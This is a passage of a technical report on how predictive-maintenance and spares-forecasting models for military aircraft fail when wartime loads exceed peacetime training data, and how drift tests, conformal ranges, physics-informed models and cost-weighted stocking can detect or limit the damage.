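Even these tests do not always go beyond the training range. When Goodarzi and colleagues held out 20 percent cooling, the model had trained on levels both above and below it. When they held out 3 or 100 percent, the test level fell outside the training range. The motor-load test on bearings has the same mixture, with two inner and two outer loads. Overall accuracy averages the easier and harder cases, although only the harder ones resemble a war that brings heavier loads than any in training.

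### How far the results apply to war

The short-to-long test on simulated engines most closely resembles a known wartime change. The F-117A's sorties became more than three times as long in 1991, and in the simulation a similar shift from short to long flights more than tripled the error of an unadapted model. That figure cannot be carried over to a fighter because the simulated engines fly airline routes, without hard turns, heavy weapons or desert dust.

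Adaptation also needs more data than a force is likely to have at the start of a war. For the transfer from FD001 to FD002, da Costa and colleagues used sensor readings from FD002 engines that ran to failure, withholding only the failure dates. They acknowledge that operators usually do not have records of complete engine lives under the new conditions. After two weeks of war, a squadron would have two weeks of readings, mostly from engines far from failure, and matching can hide wear in that situation. Exercises or earlier deployments could supply more complete records if the flying was similar.

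Most of the adaptation experiments also treat the new conditions as fixed. Wang and colleagues warn that current methods may perform poorly when routes, weather and maintenance schedules keep changing. A model adapted to the F-16Cs' restricted flying early in the Gulf buildup would have needed adapting again, first for combat-style training and then for combat.

The simulations also leave out changes in people's judgment. A simulated engine fails when its health reaches a set limit, which is the same in every flight regime. Matching sensor readings would not reveal a change like the F-117A wing's stricter standard for navigation units, because such a change appears only in failure records, which these methods don't use.

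There is little evidence from working fleets. Wang and colleagues write that operators have used domain adaptation to move models between fleets and to new versions of an engine, but they name no airline and give no accuracy figures.

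## Detecting that a model has left the conditions it was trained on

Heavy use and a developing fault can change the same sensor readings. Exhaust temperature, for example, rises with both power and wear, so a monitoring system can report a fault when the aircraft is only being flown hard, or attribute a real fault to hard flying.

Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction*, measured this confusion using an electric motor on a test bench. They trained detectors only on data from the healthy motor, then tested whether the detectors rated a motor with one broken rotor bar as more anomalous. The scores below are areas under the curve, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Low loads" means the training data stopped at 25 percent of full load.

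| Test load | One type of sensor, trained on all loads | One type of sensor, trained on low loads | Combined sensors, trained on all loads | Combined sensors, trained on low loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 75% | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

A score of 0.24 is much worse than guessing. It means that in about three comparisons out of four, the detector gave the healthy motor a higher anomaly score than the broken one. The combined detector, which predicts each type of signal from the others (such as vibration from current) and checks for a mismatch, lost less accuracy at high load. This fault is also hard to detect at full load even when the training data comes from full load, so unfamiliar conditions explain only part of the low scores.

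### Subtracting the effect of operating conditions

The usual remedy is to predict what each sensor should read on a healthy machine under the current conditions and to monitor the difference, called the residual:

*residual = actual reading − reading expected under these conditions*

In *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026) built an alarm system for NASA's simulated engines. For the data sets with six flight regimes, they trained a network on the first 85 percent of each engine's life to predict every sensor reading from altitude, speed and throttle. A second network learned to reproduce the normal pattern of residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted readings. The system raises an alarm when the second network's error exceeds its training average by a set number of standard deviations, such as 2.5.

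With one flight regime, where no correction was necessary, the system detected 98 to 100 percent of the windows near the end of an engine's life. With six regimes it detected 73 to 80 percent, even after the correction and with all six regimes in the training data. Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to effects of the operating conditions that the correction did not remove. On the simplest data set, the system raised false alarms in only 3.4 percent of healthy windows, but healthy windows were so common that about four out of five alarms were false.

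Adeel (2026), in *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS*, used a simpler correction, which subtracts the current regime's average from each reading and divides the result by that regime's standard deviation. On the hardest data set, this reduced the typical error in forecasts of remaining life only from 30.4 to 29.1 flights. Uncorrected readings did at least as well, with an error of 28.1 flights, when the model also received each engine's recent history in the same regime. On another data set, the correction reduced the typical error but raised NASA's penalty score.

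All these corrections need healthy data from the conditions where they are applied. Suppose a healthy engine's exhaust is at 600°C at 80 percent power, and the training flights, all between 70 and 90 percent, show a rise of 5°C for each extra point of power. Extending that line gives 700°C at full power. If healthy engines actually reach 730°C, every one of them will have a residual of 30°C at full power. An engine with a fault that adds 25°C at 80 percent power would then have a smaller residual than a healthy engine at full power. If healthy engines reach only 675°C, a fault that adds 25°C at full power would leave no residual. Adeel's method sorts each flight into one of six known regimes, so it would compare a flight in a seventh regime with the wrong average.

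It helps to separate what the operator asks of a machine from how the machine responds. *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) does this by treating control settings and sensor measurements as different kinds of input. A physical model can also supply the expected reading. In one test in *SPECTRA* (2026), when the temperature and vibration of an undamaged structure changed, the features calculated from its sensors shifted noticeably, but the mismatch with the physical model grew by only 0.1 percent and caused no lasting false alarm. This is a single case, but any fleet could run a similar check by flying fault-free aircraft in new conditions and counting the alarms.

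Another option is to adjust the alarm limit continually to recent readings. Jensen and colleagues tested such a limit on a detector trained only at low loads. It found 92 percent of the faulty samples, and 96 percent of its alarms were correct. However, healthy running came before faulty running in these tests, so the limit could settle at a healthy level first. If an aircraft arrives at a desert base already worn, the limit may adjust to the wear, and the detector may miss it.

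### Tests on the inputs

A two-sample test compares recent readings with those in the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two sets:

*D = largest value, over all x, of |share of old readings below x − share of new readings below x|*

If 90 percent of training sorties lasted less than two hours but only 20 percent of recent ones did, *D* is at least 0.7. With a large training set and 50 recent sorties, chance alone produces a *D* above about 0.19 only 5 percent of the time. Ten sorties would be enough to detect a change this large, so a squadron could get an alarm on its first day of combat.

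The population stability index, another common measure, divides the readings into bins and adds up a term for each:

*PSI = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)*

Many companies set an alarm at a population stability index (PSI) of 0.2, which is too low for small batches. With ten bins and 50 readings, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly 9 ÷ 50, or 0.18. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with 14 inputs and no real change, and counted the days with a false alarm.

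| Records per day | PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The classifier in the last column is a model that distinguishes new records from old ones and raises an alarm if it labels enough of them correctly. When Singh shifted one input, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the change on up to 90 percent of days and the classifier on up to 46 percent. The maximum mean discrepancy test had few false alarms but detected almost nothing at its default settings.

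Singh used census records, not maintenance data, and some of the figures are puzzling. A test set to a 5 percent false-alarm rate should produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days on a single input, several times more than the table shows. The finding about PSI and small batches is more credible because it agrees with the arithmetic. It also matters for a squadron of 12 aircraft, which produces only 24 flights a day if each flies twice.

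False alarms become more likely as the number of sensors grows. If an analyst tests 21 independent sensors every day at the 5 percent level, at least one will give a false alarm on about 66 percent of days. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which brings the share of days with a false alarm back to about 5 percent but makes small changes harder to detect.

Testing sensors one at a time can also miss an unusual combination. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of readings *x* lies from the training average μ, allowing for the way the readings normally vary together:

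*d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)*

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each reading varies and how it varies with the others. Suppose power and exhaust temperature have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the distance is about 1.5. If temperature is 1.5 above and power is 1.5 below, the distance is about 6.7, even though neither reading is unusual by itself. Analysts can calculate the distance after one flight, without waiting for a batch.

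Input tests detect new missions, climates and loads well, provided that someone records them. They cannot detect sand in the hydraulic fluid if no sensor measures it, or a change in what crews report as a fault. Some newer methods measure distance between features inside a neural network instead of between raw readings. As *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out, the network may never have learned features that separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, in which case no distance measure can tell them apart.

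### Disagreement among several models

An analyst can train several networks on the same records from different random starting points. They should agree where the data constrain them and may differ elsewhere. For *M* networks with forecasts μ₁ to μ_M and an average forecast of μ̄:

*disagreement = (1/M) × sum of (μ_m − μ̄)²*

If five networks forecast 40, 41, 42, 43 and 44 remaining flights, their disagreement, measured as variance, is 2, which is a standard deviation of 1.4 flights. If they forecast 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, the variance is 450, a standard deviation of 21 flights. This check works on every forecast as soon as the model makes it and needs no failure records from the new conditions.

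*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between networks in its rule for detecting faults. If the networks' predictions differ too much, the system reports that the machine is out of range. If the predictions agree, it reports a fault when the residual is large and draws no conclusion when the residual is small. The alarm limit widens as the predictions become less certain. The figures below are averages over individual fault tests on a gasoline engine and on the exhaust-cleaning system of a heavy truck.

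| Rule | Engine: false alarms | Engine: missed faults | Truck: false alarms | Truck: missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 4.8% | 54% | 13.8% | 51% |
| Widening limit | 0.7% | 58% | 4.7% | 64% |
| Widening limit and out-of-range rule | 0.4% | 67% | 4.0% | 73% |

On both machines, the widening limit removed most of the false alarms. Adding the out-of-range rule removed few more and caused the system to miss another 9 percent of faults, because a fault can push readings outside the training range and the system then discards those readings. A force at war should therefore not treat an "out of range" report as a sign that the machine is healthy.

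Disagreement among networks can also fail to reveal unfamiliar data. If the networks did not use an input during training, a large change in that input may not make them disagree. Networks of the same design can make the same mistake, for example by continuing a curve in nearly the same straight line. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) found that groups of networks flagged most unfamiliar bearing data and did better than two other ways of estimating uncertainty. But flagging an unfamiliar fault is easier than estimating how wrong a forecast is.

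### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a range around a forecast, based on the model's errors on units held back from training. Suppose an analyst holds back 99 engines, makes one forecast for each and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a 95 percent range, the analyst takes the 95th error, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that error is 30 flights, a forecast of 60 flights becomes a range of 30 to 90.

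The range will contain the true value at least 95 percent of the time, whatever model produced the forecast, if the new engine is exchangeable with the held-back ones. Exchangeable roughly means that the new engine could just as well have been one of them. The guarantee is an average over all engines, so coverage can be lower for those close to failure. With fewer than 19 held-back engines, the method cannot give a finite 95 percent range, and with 20 the largest error alone determines the width.

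Wartime operation violates the assumption that new data are exchangeable with earlier data. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution and all of them double, a range of 30 flights either side of the prediction that used to contain the true value 95 percent of the time will contain it about 67 percent of the time. The output will not show this change, because the range will still be 30 flights either way.

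*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 ways of producing ranges meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time, using seven engineering data sets. When test cases resembled the training data, the conformal methods' ranges contained the true value in at least 94.6 percent of cases on every data set. Under the most severe shifts, average coverage fell to between 40 and 75 percent for the 11 methods that always gave a range. Adjusting the methods' settings on the original data helped under mild shifts but not, on average, under severe ones.

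A model's good coverage in familiar conditions is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in a war. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (Sharma, 2025) reports coverage of 93.5 to 95.2 percent on NASA's standard engine tests, where the test engines fly in the same regimes as the training engines. Zhang and colleagues got 93 to 97 percent on airliner compressors after recalibrating to each new one. This is more encouraging, but each figure comes from a single compressor.

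A method can also achieve high coverage by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Lawal and colleagues' study includes a data set on wear in a ship's gas turbine, with training at speeds up to 21 knots and testing at 24 to 27. One method's ranges covered every test case but were twice as wide as the entire spread of values in the data.

Analysts can also get misleadingly narrow ranges by treating every reading as a separate case. Lawal and colleagues compared holding back whole engines with holding back random readings from engines the model had trained on. The model's errors on those familiar engines were too small to represent its errors on new ones. For one conformal method, coverage on new engines was 96 percent with whole engines held back and 90 percent with random readings held back. In the worst-covered stage of engine life, coverage was 90 percent with whole engines and 78 percent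 with random readings.

### Reweighting and the effective sample size

If only the inputs have shifted, analysts can correct the ranges by giving more weight to the held-back engines that most resemble the new ones:

*weight = how common this kind of use is now ÷ how common it was in the held-back data*

Suppose 5 of 100 held-back engines flew mostly heavy sorties, but half of all engines do so in war. Each of the five gets a weight of 0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10, and each of the other 95 gets 0.50 ÷ 0.95 = 0.53. The analyst sorts the errors as before but adds up weights instead of counting engines. The total includes the weight of the new engine, whose error is unknown.

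The price is a smaller effective sample size:

*effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)*

In this example the weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 526, so the effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ 526, or 19. The 100 engines provide about as much information as 19 equally weighted ones. The method can still give a finite range for a new engine on light sorties, but not for one on heavy sorties. In the heavy case, the known errors carry a weight of 100 out of 110, or 91 percent, which is short of the required 95. About 190 held-back engines with the same mix would be enough for both.

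As in training, weighting cannot help with conditions that are missing from the data, because there are no errors from them to weight. *KMM-CP* (2026) states formally that the guarantee holds only if every kind of input in the new conditions also had some chance of appearing in the old ones. The relation between inputs and failure must also stay the same.

Lawal and colleagues' results show what happens when these conditions fail. The table gives five of their severe shifts.

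| Data | New conditions | Effective sample size | Cases with no finite range | Coverage of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gas turbine | Higher speeds | 86 | 100% | – |
| Concrete | Older samples | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Power plant | Hotter weather | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Air-quality sensor | First winter | 33 | 68% | 95% |
| NASA engines | Unseen fan fault | 367 | 37% | 97% |

In the first three rows, the test data lay outside the training range, and the method rightly gave no answer in nearly every case. The few answers it gave about concrete were often wrong. On the engines with a fault absent from the training data, it answered most of the time and did well, although the theory did not guarantee this.

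In a separate test with milder shifts, Lawal and colleagues replaced the estimated weights with exact ones. The method gave no answer 28 percent of the time, up from 26 percent with estimated weights, so the obstacle was a shortage of relevant cases, not poor weight estimates. Working fleets pose a further problem because many of their records end before failure. *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift* (2025) extends the method to such records, but tests it on simulations and data from breast cancer patients, not machines.

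### Comparing forecasts with removals

The most direct test compares the forecast number of removals with the number that crews record. The analyst first recalculates the forecast using the hours or sorties that crews actually flew. The test can catch a change in any cause of removals, including one that no sensor measures.

If the corrected forecast for a pump is 4 removals in 30 days and removals follow a Poisson distribution, 10 or more will occur by chance only about 0.8 percent of the time, so 10 removals are a clear sign of a change. If the forecast for a valve is 0.5 removals, 2 or more will occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. Two removals are therefore only weak evidence of a change, even though they are four times the forecast, and a fourfold rise in a rare failure can pass unnoticed.

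The next table sets each alarm at the lowest count that keeps false alarms below 1 percent.

| Forecast removals in 30 days | Alarm at | False alarms | Detection if the rate doubles | Detection if the rate quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.2% | 2% | 14% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.8% | 28% | 96% |
| 20 | 32 | 0.8% | 91% | Nearly 100% |

Even for the pump, the test would usually miss a doubled failure rate in the first month. Pooling the valve's records from eight similar squadrons would raise the forecast from 0.5 failures to 4 and make a fourfold rise easy to detect within a month. A single squadron might need half a year to detect it.

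Forecasts that are too high are even harder to detect for parts that are rarely removed. If a forecast of 4 pump removals is correct, the probability of seeing none is about 2 percent, so seeing none is good evidence that the forecast is too high. A correct forecast of 0.5 valve removals would still produce none 61 percent of the time, so seeing none is only weak evidence of an error.

The extra variability of real removals makes false alarms more common. If the variance is four times the average and the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which analysts often use for such data, 10 or more pump removals would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time instead of 0.8 percent. Analysts therefore need to base each part's limits on its own peacetime variability. They also need to account for the number of parts they monitor, since a 0.8 percent false-alarm rate across 1,000 parts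 gives eight false alarms a month.

Removals triggered by a model's forecast should not count as confirming it. If crews pull every pump the model rates as close to failure, removals will match the forecast even if all the pumps were sound. Only inspecting the removed pumps can show whether the model was right.

Software can run this kind of comparison continuously by watching for a rise in a model's errors. *What Changed?* (2026) compared several standard methods and tried to tune each to give no false alarms on unchanged data. DDM and EDDM gave false alarms at every setting tried. At settings that avoided false alarms, Page–Hinkley missed every change in one set of artificial data, and ADWIN missed 60 percent of them. The successfully tuned methods also raised alarms when only the inputs had shifted, which could lead an analyst to retrain a model whose learned relation was still correct.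 The tests did not use maintenance data, but the removal counts show the same trade-off between false alarms and missed changes.

### What an alarm or silence can prove

An input alarm shows that the data have changed, but the forecasts may still be accurate. The change may not affect wear, as when a squadron moves from day to night flying, or the relationship the model learned may still hold in the new conditions. The data may also be at fault, for example if a software update starts recording temperatures in Fahrenheit. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes reproducing the observed change in old records whose outcomes are known and measuring how much the model's error grows. For the temperature fault, an analyst could convert the old readings to Fahrenheit and rerun the model. For a new mix of familiar missions, the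 analyst could resample the old flights to match. This method cannot test the model on a mission that nobody has flown, because the old records contain no flights like it.

The absence of a warning is just as inconclusive. For the NASA engines with an unseen fan fault, the effective sample size was 367, slightly higher than the 344 for ordinary test engines, so it gave no sign that the engines were failing in a new way. For the air-quality sensor, no more than 1.6 percent of readings after November fell outside the earlier range on any one input, yet one method's coverage dropped to between 69 and 74 percent in each month from December to March. Tests on data from before December had given no warning of the drop.

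Removal counts may raise no alarms simply because the part rarely fails, or because crews under pressure have stopped recording their work, as many did in 1991.

Analysts can learn more by combining the test results. If the inputs have changed but removals of common parts still match the forecast after a month, the model is probably still accurate for those parts, though this is little evidence about rare ones. If removals rise while the inputs look normal, the cause may be wear that no sensor measures or a stricter standard for what counts as broken. Someone has to examine the removed parts to find the cause. This can take weeks, so the unit needs a fallback rule for deciding what to replace in the meantime.

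## Engineering choices that limit the damage

Most of the choices that limit the damage have to be made before a war. By the time an alarm shows that a forecast no longer fits, units have already packed their spares kits, and nobody can go back to collect missing records.

### Recording how hard each part has worked

A record of flying hours shows two parts with 500 hours each as the same, even if one flew under heavier load. If a part lasts 1,000 hours at normal load and its damage grows as the fifth power of load, a copy that flew all 500 hours at normal load has 500 left. A copy that flew half its hours at 20 percent above normal has used the equivalent of about 870 normal-load hours and has about 130 left. Air Force engineers who monitor aircraft structures already correct for this by multiplying flight hours by a severity factor based on load. A similar factor for a pump could use pressure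 and temperature.

Sorties, landings and mission types are easier to record because operations staff log them anyway. They matter because, as Sherbrooke notes, units in Desert Storm needed substantially fewer spares than expected even though their sorties were much longer than planned. Tracking individual parts takes more work but can also save money. *A Condition Based Maintenance Approach to Forecasting B-1 Aircraft Parts* (DeFrank, 2017) cites research by Deshpande, Iyer and Cho on a US Coast Guard stocking policy that took the age of parts into account and cost 22 percent less on average than one that ignored it. The Coast Guard could use such a policy because its computers track parts by serial number and usage.

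Adding more boxes to a form may not produce better data. DeFrank searched the Air Force's central logistics database for readings that showed the condition of B-1 bomber parts and found none. The database held codes for how a part had malfunctioned and how maintainers had responded, but maintainers doubted the codes' accuracy. People enter the codes by hand and may pick a common one to finish sooner. They are likely to be more tempted to do this at high tempo, which is a reason to record data automatically. But automatically recorded data can be hard to obtain. DeFrank tried to get raw B-1 sensor data from the contractor that kept it and gave up after a long wait.

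### Exercises and deliberate trials

Better instruments add little unless some aircraft fly hard while they are recording, and exercises are one source of such flying. In the mid-1980s, the Coronet Warrior exercises revealed that units had serious trouble keeping their jamming pods working. According to Pyles and Shulman, the Air Force responded by creating the traveling teams that test pods on parked aircraft, and it increased their number from two to five for the Gulf War.

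Equipment design also affects how much crews can learn in peacetime. Most pods carried a single secret setting, and reprogramming a pod could take eight hours. One newer pod had a separate training mode that the pilot could select in the cockpit, so crews could test most of the pod in flight without exposing the combat settings. It was expensive, and only a few units had it in 1991.

Exercises are short, and units may bring their most reliable aircraft, so they are better for revealing new kinds of failure than for measuring failure rates. Measuring rates takes a lot of flying. Suppose a part needs 5 replacements per 1,000 flying hours on two-hour sorties, and planners want to know whether hours or landings cause the wear. In 4,000 hours of six-hour sorties, they would expect 20 replacements if hours are the cause and about 7 if landings are. If they concluded that hours were the cause after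 13 or more replacements, and landings after 12 or fewer, they would be wrong by chance at most about 4 percent of the time. A squadron of 12 aircraft would need about 14 months to fly 4,000 hours at the 0.8 hours a day that fighters at home averaged during the Gulf War. The same flights would provide data on every other part of the aircraft, which makes the cost easier to justify, but the Air Force still turned down Sherbrooke's proposal for such an experiment.

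Bench tests are cheaper for a single part, and they are most informative at high load. If damage is known to follow a power of the load, a 10 percent error in measuring damage per hour changes the estimated exponent by about 2 at 5 percent overload, but by only about 0.24 at 50 percent. For a part that lasts 1,000 hours at normal load, narrowing the exponent from a range of 4–6 to 4.8–5.2 narrows the forecast life at 50 percent overload from 88–198 hours to 121–143. The actual life may still fall outside that range, because a bench does not reproduce dust, vibration and rushed maintenance all at once.

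### Records that survive a broken network

In the first weeks of the 1990 buildup, the supply computers that units took to the Gulf depended on computers at their home bases to order replacements. When the links failed, the home computers did not always reorder what the units had used. Units got urgent parts by telephone and fax instead, but a phone call does not leave a record that an analyst can later match to an aircraft and a sortie.

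A more robust system would store every transaction on the unit's own computer, with the time, the part's serial number and a unique transaction number. The central computer would accept transactions in any order and discard duplicates. The unit would delete its copy only after the central computer confirmed receipt. With this design, the floppy disks that units mailed home in 1990 would have been slow but usable. The drawbacks are extra software, training for staff who rarely use the offline mode, and the risk that an enemy captures a computer with a full history of the unit's activity.

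### Testing on the hardest flights

If analysts have records of load, mission and base, they can hold out the hardest mission, the hottest base or the highest loads for testing instead of random flights. They can then repeat the test with a different group held out, and report the worst result as well as the average. The main evidence for this approach comes from experiments by Goodarzi and colleagues, in which testing on held-out groups revealed weak models that had passed tests on randomly chosen data.

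A straight line fitted to loads within 5 percent of normal underestimates damage by 7 percent at 10 percent overload and by 20 percent at 20 percent overload. An analyst who sees the error growing this way has good reason not to use the line at 50 percent overload, where its estimate is 54 percent too low. Random tests within the training range would not have revealed this growth in error.

Hard flights are rare, and if the ones used for testing contain only five failures, the measured error is very rough no matter how many easy flights the fleet has flown. Analysts who compare dozens of models on the same hard flights will also tend to pick one that did well by luck, so they need a second group of hard flights for the final check. After testing, they can refit the chosen model to all the data, including the hard flights. The hardest training mission may still be much easier than combat,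 so the error in war could be well above the measured error.

### Adding known laws of damage

A physics-informed model combines learned relations with known laws of wear, heat or fatigue. One such law, Paris' law, describes how a crack grows:

*crack growth per load cycle = C × (ΔK)^m*

ΔK measures how much the stress at the crack's tip varies during each cycle, and engineers find the constants *C* and *m* by testing the material. Nothing constrains a neural network trained on gentle flights to follow this law at higher loads, but a model that contains the law will follow it.

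*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, a systematic review of 212 studies published in August 2026, describes four ways to add such knowledge:

- **Simulated data.** Engineers run a physical simulation under conditions that the fleet has not met and add the results to the training data. After training, nothing forces the model to obey the physics, so its forecasts are only as good as the simulation's coverage.
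- **Structure.** Engineers build the law into the model. For example, a network might estimate the stress on each flight, and a fixed formula would then turn stress into crack growth. The model has to obey the law, but engineers must design a new one for each type of part.
- **Training penalty.** The computer minimizes *forecast error + λ × violation of the law*. This is easy to add to an existing network, but the model can still break the law, and engineers usually choose the weight λ by trial and error.
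- **Separate models.** A physical model and a learned model work together. Aizpurua and colleagues did this for a ship's electric motor. Their learned models predicted the motor's torque from wind and vessel speed, and then its temperature. A standard aging formula turned the temperature into wear on the insulation.

A simpler rule is that damage never decreases. It applies to almost any part that wears out, but it does little to prevent errors when the tempo changes. The straight line in the fatigue example obeys it and still predicts more than twice the true life at 50 percent overload.

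The reviewed studies consistently report that physics-informed models are more accurate than ordinary ones, but few isolate the effect of the physics by testing the same model without it. Most compare an elaborate physics-informed model with a simple baseline, so the gain could come from the larger model or from extra tuning.

Evidence about new conditions is thinner still. The review separates tests on held-out conditions within the span of the training data from tests on conditions outside it. Most claims of better generalization rest on the first kind of test, and studies almost never include the second. One of the few partial exceptions is a test-bench experiment by S. K. Singh and colleagues, who combined a physical model of a diesel engine with a neural network. The combined model diagnosed faults better than a purely learned one at engine speeds absent from training, but the experiment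 did not test forecasts of remaining life. About half of all the studies concern lithium-ion batteries or bearings, where the physics is well known and public data are plentiful.

The review also warns against using test data to build the model. Abiria and colleagues did this when they fitted the constants in two fatigue laws to their complete data set before splitting it into training and test records. Analysts who test on hard flights need to exclude those flights when fitting the physical constants as well as when training the network.

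Nobody can yet say how much time and computation these models take to build. None of the studies reports the working time its model took, and only one gives the computation for every model it compares. The work is probably considerable for a fleet with thousands of kinds of part, because each law has to suit the part. The approach makes most sense for a few expensive or dangerous parts whose wear engineers already understand.

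### A physics-based forecast for the B-1

DeFrank used Air Force supply records to test a simpler kind of physics-based forecast, which Wallace and colleagues had developed at the Logistics Management Institute in 2000. Instead of using one rate per flying hour, the model estimates separate contributions from flying hours, sorties, extra landings and time on the ground. In the institute's own tests on the C-5, C-17, KC-135 and F-16, it beat the flying-hour rule in all 16 comparisons.

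DeFrank chose 40 kinds of B-1 part, fitted the model to demand from 2012 to 2015, and forecast each quarter of 2016. The parts fell into four groups of ten by demand pattern. Smooth demand is frequent and steady in size, while erratic demand is frequent but varies in size. Intermittent demand has gaps between orders of similar size, and lumpy demand has gaps and varying sizes. The errors below are scaled so that common and rare parts can be compared, and lower is better. DeFrank ran each method with and without an adjustment for rising or falling demand.

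| Demand pattern | Physics-based | Physics-based, trend-adjusted | Eight-quarter average | Eight-quarter average, trend-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.32 |
| Lumpy | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| Intermittent | 2.26 | 2.28 | 1.70 | 1.96 |
| Erratic | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| All 40 parts | 1.54 | 1.47 | 1.27 | 1.39 |

Overall, the physics-based model did worse than the Air Force's usual eight-quarter average. DeFrank concludes that it did better for parts with smooth or lumpy demand, and estimates that using it for those parts would have removed $12.6 million of forecast error on the B-1.

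Both advantages are doubtful. Among the smooth parts, the physics-based model was more accurate for five and less accurate for the other five. Among the lumpy parts, the simple average did just as well once it had the same trend adjustment, so the physics didn't visibly improve accuracy. The advantage for lumpy parts also comes entirely from one landing wheel. Without it, the trend-adjusted physics-based model averages 1.53 and the ordinary eight-quarter average 1.20. DeFrank reports both differences as statistically significant, but the calculation uses a multiplier of 0.06. The standard value for samples of this size is about 2.1, and with it neither difference is significant.

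The study is also a weak test of whether physics helps when tempo changes. In the B-1 records, sorties rose and fell so closely with flying hours that DeFrank dropped sorties from the model. That removed the input that would matter most if sorties became longer. DeFrank also gave the model the actual mix of training and combat flying in 2016, which a planner would have had to guess. The results do not compare accuracy at normal and high tempo, so the model might still help in the situation it was designed for.

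### How unequal costs change the number of spares

A planner can limit the harm from a poor forecast without improving the forecast, by taking into account what each kind of error costs. Suppose a missing pump costs more than an unused one. For a single part and a single period, the cheapest stock is the smallest number *s* for which

*probability that failures do not exceed s ≥ shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)*

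In this invented example, a squadron expects an average of 4 pump failures in 30 days, and failures follow the Poisson distribution. Each unused pump costs $10,000 in storage, transport and tied-up money. Each missing pump costs $90,000 in lost missions. By the formula, the probability that the stock covers every failure should be at least 90 ÷ (90 + 10), or 0.9. That probability is 0.889 with six pumps and 0.949 with seven, so the planner stocks seven.

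Considering one pump at a time gives the same answer. The squadron has an 11.1 percent chance of needing a seventh pump, so taking one saves an average of about $10,000 in shortage costs. The pump has an 88.9 percent chance of going unused, which adds an average cost of about $8,900, so it is worth taking. An eighth pump is not, because it would save about $4,600 and cost about $9,500.

Now suppose the planner thinks a war has a 50% chance of doubling the failure rate. The table shows the best stock level for each of three shortage costs.

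| Cost of each missing pump | Average of 4 failures | Even chance of 4 or 8 | Average of 8 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| $90,000 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| $990,000 | 9 | 14 | 15 |

When a missing pump is very expensive, the best stock for a planner who is unsure whether the failure rate will double is almost the same as for one who knows it will. If each missing pump costs $90,000, taking ten pumps instead of seven adds about $22,000 to the expected cost if the rate stays at 4, but saves about $94,000 if it doubles.

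Analysts can build the same preference into a machine learning model. If training penalizes each missing part nine times as much as each surplus part, the model learns to forecast a number that will be enough about 90 percent of the time. For parts that rarely fail, Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the training penalty to favor overprediction, using a deliberately high Poisson forecast, or forecasting the time to failure. For remaining useful life, training should penalize forecasts that are too long more heavily than those that are too short, as NASA's scoring rule does.

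The lopsided penalty alone does not correct for a shift. Seven pumps are enough 95 percent of the time at the peacetime rate, but only 45 percent of the time if the rate doubles. The extra protection in the table's middle column comes from the planner's judgment that the rate might double, and the planner cannot base that judgment on peacetime records. The penalty for a missing pump is also a judgment, and every unit has a reason to set it high. If planners pad the stock of every part, they soon run out of money and cargo space.

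### When to stop using the forecast

Predictive maintenance software should sometimes withhold a forecast. Engineers can record the range of loads, temperatures and mission lengths over which a model passed its tests, and program the software to give no estimate of remaining life outside that range. Methods for detecting distribution shift can trigger this response, but maintainers then need another rule for deciding when to replace the part.

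One option is to replace parts at a conservative limit. Suppose tests have covered loads only up to 5 percent above normal, and an aircraft begins flying at 20 percent above. If engineers are confident that the damage exponent is between 4 and 6, they can expect the part to last between 335 and 482 hours. Replacing it at 335 hours is safe across that range, provided that individual parts vary little. If the true exponent is 5, crews lose 67 hours of each part's 402-hour life and use 20 percent more parts than necessary. In a war with few spares, that may be acceptable for a part whose failure could destroy the aircraft, but not for one whose failure only ends a mission.

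Inspection wastes fewer sound parts, but it takes labor and generates repair work. In 1991, the traveling teams found many faulty jamming pods, but a single automated test at a repair shop could take up to 18 hours, and a pod with several faults could take days. Shops fell behind, and the Air Force had to send more pods from units at home. One squadron that stayed home had only four working pods by the end of the war. Inspection also cannot find faults that appear only in flight.

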